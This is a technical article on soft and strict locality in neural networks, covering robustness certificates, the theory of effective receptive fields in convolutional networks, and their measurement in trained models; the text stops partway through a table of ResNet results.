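# Soft locality in neural networks: effective receptive fields, sparse attention and robustness

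## Strict and soft locality

Many neural networks make a large number of predictions from a single input. A segmentation network, for instance, assigns a label such as "road" or "person" to every pixel in a photograph. Locality describes how much of the input each prediction depends on. In a strictly local network, only a fixed part of the input can affect a given prediction. In a softly local network, the whole input can affect it, but a small part accounts for most of the effect. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues introduced these terms in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), a study of how many predictions an attacker can change at once by tampering with the input.

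### Predictors with many outputs

Networks perform the same kind of task on graphs and texts as on images. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations, and a node classifier assigns a subject to every paper. A named-entity recogniser labels each word of a document as part of a person's name, part of a place name, or neither. In each case, the network maps one input $x$ with $D_{\text{in}}$ entries (pixels, node attributes or words) to $D_{\text{out}}$ predictions, where $f_n(x)$ is the $n$-th prediction. The range of entries in $x$ that affect $f_n(x)$ depends mostly on the operation the network uses to mix information between positions.

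A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input, commonly 3×3 pixels. It multiplies the nine values in the window by nine learned weights, adds the products and writes the sum at the position of the window's centre. Then it moves the window and repeats the operation with the same weights. (Colour images have three values per pixel, so they need three times as many weights.) The window's width is the kernel size, and the length of each move is the stride. Between convolutions, the network applies a simple function to each value separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A single layer therefore combines only adjacent pixels, but a stack of layers reaches further because each value in the second layer's window already combines several pixels.

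Self-attention, the mixing operation of transformers, has no window. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in a text and small square patches in an image, and represents each token as a vector. For every pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ a self-attention layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ from the two vectors, then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

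The new vector for token $i$ is an average over all tokens $j$, each passed through a learned linear map and weighted by $a_{ij}$. The table of all these weights is the attention map, and each of its rows sums to one. Since an exponential is never zero, every token contributes at least a trace to every other after one layer, however far apart they stand. *Locally Smoothed Neural Networks* (2017) draws the contrast in these terms: soft attention weights the different subsets of the input, where hard attention would select some and drop the rest. (Language models that write from left to right do block later tokens, so there each token draws only on itself and the ones before it.)

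Graph neural networks combine information from nodes connected by edges. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design, each layer applies a linear map to every node's vector and then averages the resulting vectors over each node's direct neighbours.

### Attackers, budgets and certificates

An adversarial attacker slightly alters an input to change the network's prediction. The adversarial budget limits the size of the alteration. For images, researchers usually bound a norm of the change, $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $x'$ is the altered image. With $p = 2$, the norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. If grey values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon = 1$ can turn one black pixel white or shift 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. For graphs whose attributes are all zeros and ones, a count is more natural. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt,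 Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023), first presented in 2021 and the starting point for the 2022 paper, sets separate limits on how many attribute bits and how many edges the attacker may add or delete.

A predictor with many outputs offers many targets, but the attacker has only one input to alter. Formally, the attacker looks for the single $x'$ within the budget that leaves as few predictions as possible unchanged:

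$$\min_{x'} \sum_{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f_n(x') = f_n(x)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The single input can be a real obstacle. As Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues point out, misclassifying some nodes of a graph may require inserting certain edges, while misclassifying others requires leaving the same edges out.

One way to test a network's robustness is to attack it, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one that succeeds. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Without such a proof, the prediction may or may not be robust. A base certificate covers a single output, whereas a collective certificate gives a lower bound on how many outputs stay unchanged under the same perturbed input.

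Randomized smoothing is one way to get base certificates. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and predicts the majority label. Suppose the network returns that label with probability $q$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can change the majority label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. The formula depends on the network only through $q$, which is why, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the method applies to any classifier without modification. In practice $q$ must be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

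Neither the formula nor the probability $q$ contains anything about where in the input the attacker makes the change. Locality supplies that information.

### Strict locality

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues express strict locality with an indicator, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per input. For output $n$, the entry $\psi^{(n)}_d$ is 1 if input $d$ may affect the output and 0 if it may not. The requirement is that for any two inputs $x'$ and $x''$ that the attacker could produce,

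$$\sum_{d} \psi^{(n)}_d \, \mathbf{1}\left[x'_d \neq x''_d\right] = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; f_n(x') = f_n(x'').$$

The sum counts the marked entries on which the two inputs differ. If there are none, the two predictions must be equal, even if the inputs differ elsewhere. The marked entries make up the receptive field of output $n$. (The original version is for graphs, so it has one indicator for the nodes' attributes and another for the edges.)

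Every predictor satisfies this condition if all the inputs are marked, so the definition is useful only when most entries are zero. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use the term only for models in which each output depends on a small subset of inputs known in advance. A 1 means that the architecture allows the input to affect the output, not that it does, which is why the set of marked inputs is also called the theoretical receptive field.

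A two-layer graph network is the standard example. In a row of seven nodes, each joined to the next, the vector of node 4 combines nodes 3, 4 and 5 after one layer. After two layers it combines nodes 2 to 6, because the vectors of nodes 3 and 5 already include their own neighbours. An attacker who rewrites every attribute of nodes 1 and 7 therefore cannot change the label of node 4. In general, a network with $k$ layers classifies each node from its $k$-hop neighbourhood, the nodes within $k$ steps. This limit soon stops being useful as layers are added, because real graphs have short paths. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues built a six-layer GCN for Citeseer, a citation graph of some 2,100 papers, because six hops cover most or all of the graph, and they no longer count that model as strictly local.

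In graphs, unlike images, an attacker may be able to add edges, which bring new nodes into the neighbourhood. The indicator therefore has to mark every node that could enter the receptive field under any permitted change. With two layers and free choice of new edges, an attacker can bring any node within reach of any other, so the indicator has to mark the whole graph for every output, even though each output depends on only a small part of any particular graph. If the attacker can only delete edges or change attributes, marking the original two-hop neighbourhood is enough.

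For convolutional networks, the size of the field follows from kernel sizes and strides alone. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width for a network with $L$ layers, kernel sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

With 3×3 kernels and a stride of 1, each layer widens the receptive field by two pixels, so after $L$ layers it is $2L + 1$ pixels wide. Ten layers give a field of 21×21, or 441 pixels, which is less than 1% of a 256×256 image. It would take 255 such layers for every pixel to be able to affect every other pixel's label. Larger strides make the field grow faster. Three layers with a stride of 1 have a field 7 pixels wide, but the width is 15 if the first two have a stride of 2. Ten layers with a stride of 2 have a field 2,047 pixels wide, far wider than the image. When the windows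 do not overlap, as in the networks that *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) analyses, the fields form a tree. If each filter in such a network joins two neighbours, a unit in the third hidden layer depends on only four adjacent patches.

The formula covers local operations, such as convolution, pooling and functions applied value by value, but some common layers are not local. Normalisation layers subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, and their locality depends on which values go into those statistics. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, describes a variant of layer normalisation that averages over the height, width and channels of an image at once. Changing one corner pixel then shifts the mean used at every position, so a single such layer removes strict locality, whatever the kernel sizes. The variant that normalises each spatial position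 separately preserves strict locality. Batch normalisation averages over all pixels of all images in a batch during training, but it uses frozen values at prediction time and so leaves the receptive field unchanged then.

One can also impose strict locality by masking a network's input. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues took an ordinary U-Net, a convolutional segmentation network, and divided each image into a 2×2 grid. For each of the four cells, they set the rest of the image to zero and ran the network, then stitched the four results together. Whatever the U-Net computes internally, a pixel's label can depend only on the quarter of the image that contains it. The drawback is that the network must label an object at the edge of a cell without any information from the neighbouring cells.

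### Soft locality

Most networks in use have receptive fields too large for the indicator to exclude much. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues call a model softly local if each output depends on the entire input "but assigns different levels of importance to different input regions". Their definition specifies neither a measure of importance nor a numerical threshold. Read literally, it admits almost any network, because inputs rarely all matter equally to every output. In practice they guess a pattern of importance (nearby regions matter more) and check whether localized smoothing, which fits the noise to that pattern, beats smoothing with the same noise everywhere. This is a reasonable way to test whether locality is useful for a certificate, but it does not measure locality, because a poor result may mean either that the network is not local or that the guess was wrong.

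A natural way to get a number is to ask how few inputs account for nearly all of an output's dependence. Let $I^{(n)}_d(x) \ge 0$ be the influence of input $d$ on output $n$ at the input $x$, for instance the absolute value of the gradient of the output's score. (One needs the score behind the label here, because the label itself does not move under tiny changes.) Then find the smallest set $S$ with

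$$\sum_{d \in S} I^{(n)}_d(x) \;\ge\; 0.95 \sum_{d=1}^{D_{\text{in}}} I^{(n)}_d(x).$$

We can find $S$ without a search by sorting the inputs from most to least influential and adding them until their total influence reaches 95%. The size of $S$ divided by $D_{\text{in}}$ is a measure of soft locality, and the smaller it is, the more local the output.

A 256×256 image has 65,536 pixels. If all of them had equal influence, $S$ would contain 62,260. If influence instead falls off from the centre like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, $S$ is a disc of about 1,900 pixels, roughly 3% of the image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found this Gaussian falloff in convolutional networks.

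The 95% threshold is a convention, and changing it can sometimes greatly change the size of the set. For the Gaussian bell, raising it to 99% enlarges the disc only to about 2,900 pixels. But if an output has 90% of its influence on 100 pixels and the remaining 10% spread evenly over all the others, the set grows from 100 pixels at a 90% threshold to nearly 33,000, half the image, at 95%. It is therefore safer to report the whole curve of influence against set size, since a single threshold can miss a long, thin tail. The set also depends on how influence is measured. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while deleting the pixel describes the effect of a large one, and the two methods may rank pixels differently.

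A model can be both strictly and softly local. As Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues note, the outputs of a strictly local model may still depend much more on some parts of their receptive fields than on others, and an indicator of zeros and ones does not show this difference. Two models that can both draw on the whole input can also differ in how they use it. The six-layer GCN averages uniformly over each neighbourhood. APPNP, another graph network, combines predictions from the entire graph, but weights them with a version of PageRank, a score that favours well-connected nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that APPNP may be the more local of the two because it can concentrate on a few densely connected nodes. This conjecture is meant to explain a difference in certificates, and they do not test it by measuring the influence of individual nodes.

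### Nearby inputs and few inputs

The term "softly local" covers two properties that often occur together but do not have to. The first is that a model's output depends mainly on nearby inputs. A convolutional segmentation network labels a pixel mainly from the region around it. Graph models for node classification commonly rely on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class (papers mostly cite papers in their own field), so they draw mainly on a node's neighbours. The second property is that the output depends mainly on a few inputs, wherever they are. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues give the example of transformers, where each token can in principle attend to all the others, but in practice a handful, "not necessarily nearby", may determine most of its prediction.

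The size of the set $S$ measures only how few inputs influence the output. The radius around the output's own position that contains 95% of the influence measures how near those inputs are. A transformer that resolves the pronoun "she" from a name 300 words earlier may depend on only two or three tokens, but the radius is 300 words. A network that averages evenly over a window of 101×101 pixels depends only on nearby pixels, but $S$ still contains about 9,700 of them, or about 15% of a 256×256 image.

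Making a model robust by protecting the important inputs and treating the rest more roughly requires knowing which inputs are important. When importance depends on distance, one can guess this in advance, because the region around a pixel is the same in every photograph. A transformer computes its attention weights afresh for each input, so the tokens it draws on depend on the text and can change with a rewording. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a pattern may be harder for tasks other than theirs. Their experiments cover image segmentation, where the pattern follows the distance between grid cells, and node classification, where it follows how closely clusters of nodes are connected. Both patterns are based on nearness, so the case for transformers on text rests on an analogy with these tasks.

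### Architecture and measurement

Strict locality is a property of the architecture. The kernel sizes, strides and number of layers determine the receptive field before training starts. This receptive field holds for any trained weights and any input, including one constructed by an attacker, though in graphs it must allow for added edges. A proof can therefore ignore all changes outside the receptive field, as collective certificates for strictly local models do.

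Soft locality is a property of a trained model, measured on particular inputs. Retraining the same architecture on other data can widen or narrow the region that matters. Even with the weights fixed, the gradient describes the network only near one input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, which is a picture of the gradient over an image. So if a pixel lies outside the 95% set for a given photograph, small changes to it had little effect there, but it may still become important once an attacker has changed a hundred others. Averaging over thousands of photographs gives a better estimate for photographs of the same kind, but an attacker can choose an input that differs from them in a relevant way.

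## Why a convolutional network's effective receptive field is small

Convolutional networks are softly local even before training. An output's theoretical receptive field may be hundreds of pixels wide, but pixels near the centre of the field have more influence on the output than pixels near the edge, because far more paths through the network connect them to it. Luo and colleagues call the part of the field with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field (ERF). They derived that, in a plain stack of layers, the ERF's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to that number.

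### Counting paths

Luo and colleagues measure the influence of the input pixel $x_{i,j}$ on the central output $y$ by the gradient $\partial y / \partial x_{i,j}$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this gradient for every pixel in one pass from the last layer to the first. The pass starts with a gradient of 1 at the central output and 0 at all the others, and the values that arrive at the input are the gradients with respect to each pixel.

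In most networks, the gradient of an output with respect to a pixel depends on the image. The derivation therefore starts with a network whose gradients do not depend on the image. It has $n$ convolutional layers with $k \times k$ kernels, a stride of 1, one channel, every weight equal to one, and nothing between the layers. Each output is a sum of pixel values, and a pixel's gradient is the number of times its value appears in that sum. A square kernel of ones is the product of a row and a column of ones, so the derivation only has to work out a single row.

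Each value in a layer is the sum of $k$ adjacent values in the layer below. Going backwards, each value's gradient therefore spreads to $k$ adjacent positions, and where contributions overlap they add up. This is itself a convolution with the kernel. After $n$ layers, the gradient at the input is a single spike convolved $n$ times with a row of $k$ ones. For $k = 3$ the first few results are:

| Layers | Gradient at each pixel of the row |
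| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1 |

These numbers count the paths from the output to the input, where each path goes left, straight on or right at every layer. Only one path ends at the leftmost pixel, the one that goes left every time, but many end at the centre because left and right steps cancel. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so after four layers the central pixel has 19 × 19 = 361 paths and a corner pixel has one. After 20 layers, the centre of a row has about 377 million paths and the end pixel still has one.

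With $k = 2$, a path has two choices at each layer, so the number of paths to pixel $t$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$. Luo and colleagues derive this with a Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. The $n$ convolutions become $(1 + e^{-j\omega})^n$, and the coefficients of its expansion are the path counts. Larger kernels add terms inside the brackets.

### The square-root law

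Dividing the counts by their total, $k^n$, turns them into probabilities. They are the chances of ending at each pixel after $n$ random steps, where each step picks one of $k$ adjacent positions with equal probability. A single step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add up. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the sum approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. The standard deviation $\sigma_n$ and the theoretical width $w_n$ are

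$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}, \qquad w_n = n(k-1) + 1.$$

Luo and colleagues take one standard deviation as the size of the ERF, roughly its radius. A window four standard deviations wide contains about 95% of the influence along a row. For 3×3 kernels the numbers are as follows:

| Layers | Standard deviation (pixels) | Four standard deviations | Theoretical width | Share of the width |
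| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.83 | 7.3 | 11 | 66% |
| 20 | 3.65 | 14.6 | 41 | 36% |
| 100 | 8.16 | 32.7 | 201 | 16% |
| 500 | 18.3 | 73.0 | 1,001 | 7% |

Quadrupling the number of layers only doubles the width of the ERF, so its share of the theoretical width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and its share of the area shrinks faster. The smallest set of pixels with 95% of the influence is a disc with a radius of about 2.45 standard deviations, which covers 15% of the theoretical field at 20 layers and 3% at 100. For a central output, the theoretical field spans a 256-pixel image at 128 layers, while the four-standard-deviation window needs 6,144 layers to span it.

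Larger kernels widen the effective receptive field more than extra layers do because $\sigma_n$ grows almost in proportion to $k$. Thirty layers of 3×3 kernels and ten layers of 7×7 kernels both have a theoretical field 61 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is 4.5 pixels with the 3×3 kernels and 6.3 with the 7×7 kernels.

### Random weights, uneven kernels and ReLU

An untrained network has random weights, usually drawn independently with a mean of zero. The expected gradient is then zero at every pixel, since positive and negative paths cancel on average, so Luo and colleagues follow its variance instead. If each weight has variance $C$ and $g_p$ is the gradient at layer $p$, then

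$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{p-1}(i,j)] = C \sum_{a=0}^{k-1}\sum_{b=0}^{k-1} \mathrm{Var}[g_p(i+a,\, j+b)].$$

Apart from the factor $C$, this is the recursion for a kernel of ones. The factor changes only the overall scale, so the variance has the same Gaussian profile as the path counts. The typical size of a gradient is the square root of its variance, so its profile is a Gaussian $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. At 20 layers, its standard deviation is 5.2 pixels, compared with 3.65 for the variance profile. Both widths grow as $\sqrt{n}$.

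The weights within a kernel may also differ from one another. If they are positive and sum to one, they can serve as the probabilities of the random step. With weight $w(m)$ at position $m$, the variance after $n$ layers is

$$\sigma_n^2 = n\left(\sum_m m^2 w(m) - \Big(\sum_m m\, w(m)\Big)^2\right).$$

A kernel that favours its centre, such as (¼, ½, ¼), gives an effective receptive field with a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels after 20 layers. Moving all the weight to the two ends raises this to 4.5 pixels, the maximum for a kernel of width 3. The standard deviation still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so adjusting the kernel changes only the constant. This analysis treats the weights as probabilities, so it does not cover negative weights, and Luo and colleagues leave their exact analysis to future work.

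Most networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between convolutions. ReLU passes the gradient back where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, and whether ReLU passes the gradient at a given position is independent of the weights and of the gradients arriving from above, then ReLU halves the gradient's variance at each layer. Luo and colleagues give a factor of ¼ instead of ½, but a constant factor does not affect the shape of the effective receptive field. The independence is an approximation, because the weights that carry the gradient back also helped determine which inputs were positive.

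In simulations with 3×3 kernels, linear networks with uniform or random weights had Gaussian effective receptive fields (ERFs), and random-weight networks with ReLU had nearly Gaussian ones. On logarithmic axes, the size of the ERF rose with depth at a slope of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Its share of the theoretical receptive field fell at a slope of −0.43, against a predicted −0.5. Because the width of the theoretical field grows almost in proportion to depth, the two slopes must differ by about one, so they are not independent evidence.

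The theory also assumes that every layer has the same kernel or, with random weights, the same variance up to a constant factor. The Gaussian limit holds only in distribution, so it describes the influence of a region better than that of a single pixel. The error can be large near the edge of the theoretical field. For 20 layers of width-3 kernels, the Gaussian gives the end pixel about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ of the centre's influence. This is over a hundred times the true ratio, since one path leads to the end pixel and 377 million lead to the centre. The Gaussian also assigns some influence to pixels outside the theoretical field, which have none.

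### Skip connections

Residual networks (ResNets) consist of blocks that add their input to the result of a few convolutions. At each block, a gradient route passes through either the convolutions, which spread the gradient out, or the skip connection, which leaves it in place. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field*, count $2^D$ routes through $D$ blocks of $q$ convolutions each. A route that skips $d$ of the blocks behaves like a plain network of $(D-d)q$ layers, and there are $\binom{D}{d}$ such routes. The overall ERF is a sum of Gaussians weighted by these counts, and most of them are narrower than the Gaussian for the full depth.

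The most common routes skip half the blocks, so their ERFs are $1/\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the widest. Luo and colleagues give no formula for the width of the whole sum, but it can be calculated if both branches of every block carry equal weight. All the Gaussians have the same centre, so the variance of the sum is the average of their variances, which corresponds to $Dq/2$ layers. Ten blocks of two 3×3 convolutions therefore have an ERF with a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels, compared with 3.65 for 20 plain layers.

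In practice, the branches may not carry equal weight. Veit, Wilber and Belongie found in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) that most of the gradient in a 110-layer residual network comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, although the average path is 55 layers deep. With 3×3 kernels and a stride of 1, the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels for a 10-layer path and 4.8 for a 34-layer path, compared with 8.6 for a plain stack of 110 layers.

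Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for networks with infinitely many channels. They derive lower bounds on how readily such a network learns a function. Up to scaling, the constant in the bound for a residual network with $L$ layers is the sum of the constants for plain networks with 1 to $L$ layers. Skip connections carry information from the small receptive fields of the shallow networks to the output, which strengthens the bias towards the centre.

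### Striding and dilation

Striding and dilation widen the ERF because they lengthen the steps. A dilated convolution spaces out the weights of its kernel so that it reads every $d$-th pixel. Each random step is then $d$ times as long, and its variance is $d^2$ times as large. For linear networks with uniform weights, Su, Wang and Huang (2020), in *ARMA Nets*, prove that

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{d_l^2\,(k_l^2 - 1)}{12},$$

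where $k_l$ and $d_l$ are the kernel size and dilation of layer $l$. Striding has a similar effect on the layers that follow. After a layer with a stride of 2, adjacent values lie two input pixels apart, so every later step counts double. Luo and colleagues accordingly treat subsampling as dilation of all subsequent layers.

Luo and colleagues tested both operations on a network with 15 convolutional layers, replacing three of them with layers of stride 2 or with layers of dilation 2, 4 and 8. Both versions had a much larger ERF. For the dilated version with 3×3 kernels, the formula predicts that the ERF's standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 8 pixels. The theoretical width rises only from 31 to 53 pixels, so the ERF also fills a larger share of the theoretical field.

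The square-root law depends on steps of a fixed length. If the dilation doubles at every layer, the standard deviation also roughly doubles, and the ERF no longer shrinks relative to the theoretical field. Luo and colleagues remark that networks with exponentially growing fields need many more layers before the Gaussian shows clearly, but with kernels of width 2 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and so on, it never appears. Exactly one path then leads to each pixel in the field, because each whole number has exactly one binary representation, so all the pixels have equal influence however deep the network is.

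Most image networks lower the resolution only every few layers. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that in a trained ResNet-50, the effective receptive field grew from one stage to the next by roughly the ratio of their strides. This is expected when the later, longer steps account for most of the variance.

Dilation also leaves gaps in the field. A single layer with a dilation of 2 skips every second pixel, and Su and colleagues call the resulting artefacts gridding. The standard deviation measures only how far the influence extends, so it can be large even when the field has gaps.

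### A second derivation, from capacity

*Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (Donier, 2019) arrives at the square-root law without using gradients. Donier starts with a model's capacity, which in a linear model equals the number of independent parameters. He asks how this capacity divides among the inputs, meaning which dependencies the model uses its parameters to represent.

Suppose that a layer's output $j$ has capacity $\kappa_j$, and that $p_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to input $i$, scaled so that the squares of the weights into each output sum to one. Under Donier's assumptions, the capacity of input $i$ is

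$$\kappa_i = \sum_j p_{ij}^2\, \kappa_j.$$

Each output's capacity thus spreads over its inputs in proportion to the squared weights, and the total stays the same. Applying this rule layer by layer carries the capacity from the output back to the pixels, as in a random walk. If each layer changes its input only slightly, as in a residual network, the walk becomes diffusion. Capacity that starts at a single output then spreads into a Gaussian whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers it has passed through.

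The derivation makes strong assumptions. The inputs must be independent and identically distributed, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. In the basic case, only the last layer is trained. The activation function must be "pseudo-random", so irregular that its outputs for two nearly equal inputs are effectively independent. Donier places ReLU halfway between this extreme and a linear function.

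The agreement between the two derivations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both calculations follow nearly the same random walk. For random weights, the variance of the gradient also spreads in proportion to squared weights. Donier notes that his assumptions and argument closely resemble those of Luo and colleagues. His derivation also describes what skip connections preserve. In a plain network with uniform kernels of width 3, any one path through 20 layers carries about one part in 3.5 billion of the capacity. In the residual limit, the straight path keeps a substantial fraction of the capacity at any depth, because each layer's change becomes smaller as the number of layers grows.

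### After training

Neither derivation covers trained weights. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so paths that would otherwise cancel or add at random may reinforce each other systematically. Luo and colleagues found that the ERF grew during training in both networks they examined. Theories of training partly suggest what shapes the ERF during training, though each covers only a special case.

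In a network with infinitely many channels, each weight barely moves during training, and the network behaves like a kernel method, a type of regression based on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The kernel's eigenvalues determine which functions the network learns fastest. Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* that path counts appear in the lower bounds on these eigenvalues. The bounds are higher for functions that vary with pixels near the centre of the field, which suggests that the network learns these functions sooner. The upper bounds do not include path counts, so the theorem does not guarantee this. In a related experiment, a finite network with eight-pixel inputs needed less training to learn functions of two adjacent pixels than functions of two pixels with another between them.

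The bias towards the centre delays a network from learning other functions but does not prevent it. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2022) proves that infinitely wide networks whose windows do not overlap can also adapt to the task. If the correct answer depends on only $d_{\text{eff}}$ adjacent inputs, the rate at which the error falls with more training data depends on $d_{\text{eff}}$ and not on the size of the whole input. Exactly one path connects each pixel to the output in these networks, so path counting predicts no bias towards the centre. The advantage comes from the match between the hierarchy of windows and the scale of the task.

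More recent work concerns denoisers, the networks inside diffusion models. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps, and at each step the denoiser estimates the clean value of every pixel. For one kind of data, the best possible denoiser has a simple formula. If the clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, then, as *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) sets out, the influence of every pixel on every output is given by the matrix

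$$J = \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau^2 I)^{-1}.$$

This formula contains no kernel sizes or layers. For two pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and a noise variance of 1, the best estimate of one pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to that pixel's noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because the pixel's own value is reliable. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at any noise level.

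Denoisers trained on real images, which are not Gaussian, behave similarly. Kamb and Ganguli, in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), measured the gradients of trained convolutional denoisers and found that the receptive field shrinks as the noise decreases, even though the architecture stays the same. Counting paths with fixed weights cannot explain this. *When Do Local Score Models Extrapolate Across Size?* (2026) states that, even for non-Gaussian data, the influence of one pixel on the ideal estimate of another is proportional to their covariance given the noisy image. The field a denoiser needs therefore changes with the noise and can change with the image.

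Researchers disagree about how much of this locality comes from the data. Kamb and Ganguli assume it is a property of convolutional architectures and can then closely predict the outputs of trained models. Lukoianov and colleagues attribute it mainly to correlations between pixels. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), they showed that the best linear denoiser has the same pattern of influence as trained networks. The pattern is local for natural images but not for aligned photographs of faces, where distant features occupy predictable positions. They also made imperceptible changes to the pixel statistics of a training set, and the pattern that the network learned changed accordingly. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the data matter.

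Architecture still matters. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) trained denoisers with different architectures on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. Models whose receptive field was too large reproduced their training images exactly, while those whose field was too small produced badly distorted faces. Some convolutional, local denoisers also produced copies or very blurred images, so the size of the field was not the only feature that mattered.

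These results apply most directly to denoisers, for which theory specifies the ideal output. No comparable formula gives the correct label of a pixel in a street scene, and the covariance of the pixels does not determine which pixels a segmentation network should use. For segmentation networks, the path-counting theory describes the effective receptive field at the start of training, but how far the trained field departs from it has to be measured.

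## Effective receptive fields measured in trained vision networks

Researchers measure the ERF of a trained network with the same backward pass that the path-counting theory describes. They feed in an image and backpropagate from one output unit, usually the central one, to get a map with one number per pixel. They then average the maps from many images, discard the pixels below a threshold and report the remaining area. Each step involves a choice, and two reasonable sets of choices can produce ERF sizes that differ by a factor of four for the same network.

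### Choices in the measurement

An effective receptive field can be measured for a unit in any layer, and fields generally widen towards the last layer. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a comparison of image-recognition networks, measures them from the central 2×2 features of each network's second block. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) measures them from the last feature map before classification, so its measurements cover much more of the network.

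Gradients can be positive or negative, so they can cancel in a plain average. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) uses absolute values. Kim and colleagues set negative gradients to zero before averaging, which leaves out any pixel that only ever lowers the output. *SF-Mamba* (2026) uses squared gradients. Squaring a Gaussian divides its standard deviation by √2, so a field 60 pixels wide shrinks to about 42 pixels and its area halves.

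A map from a single image is sparse and depends heavily on the image's content. Raghu and colleagues average over 32 images, while *VisionHOPE* uses 50,000. Averaging more images gives a smoother map, but it can be much wider than any single-image map. If an output always depends on 100 pixels, but in a different place in each photograph, the average map is flat across the whole image even though the output is extremely local on every photograph. An averaged ERF therefore shows how near the influential pixels tend to be, but can badly overstate how many there are.

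Luo and colleagues keep every pixel whose value exceeds 4.55% of the centre's, and describe this threshold as two standard deviations. But a Gaussian falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations; at two, it is still at 13.5%. The label does fit the share of influence that the kept pixels hold. In two dimensions, the fraction of a Gaussian beyond a given distance from its centre equals its height at that distance relative to the peak, so the kept pixels hold 95.45% of the influence. This is the same share that lies within two standard deviations in one dimension.

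Luo and colleagues report the square root of the number of pixels kept, which for a Gaussian is 4.4 standard deviations. Kim and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the map and report its standard deviation. The same field can therefore measure 264 pixels by the first method and 60 by the second.

### Trained convolutional networks

Luo and colleagues reported the first measurements of this kind in 2016. They trained a 17-block ResNet without pooling or striding on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. The network reached 89% accuracy, and its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels. Its ERF grew considerably during training but still did not fill the 32×32 image. They also trained a 16-block ResNet with four halvings of resolution to segment street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its theoretical field was 505×505 pixels. Training increased its ERF from about 100 pixels across to almost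 150, or from about 3% to about 7% of the theoretical area.

Kim and colleagues measured nine ResNets and close variants, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 224×224 photographs of birds. These are the results for the five standard ResNets, with the number of layers in the name:

| Network | Theoretical width (pixels) | ERF standard deviation, horizontal / vertical (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy |
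| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 / 74 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 / 97 | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 / 62 | 76.1% |
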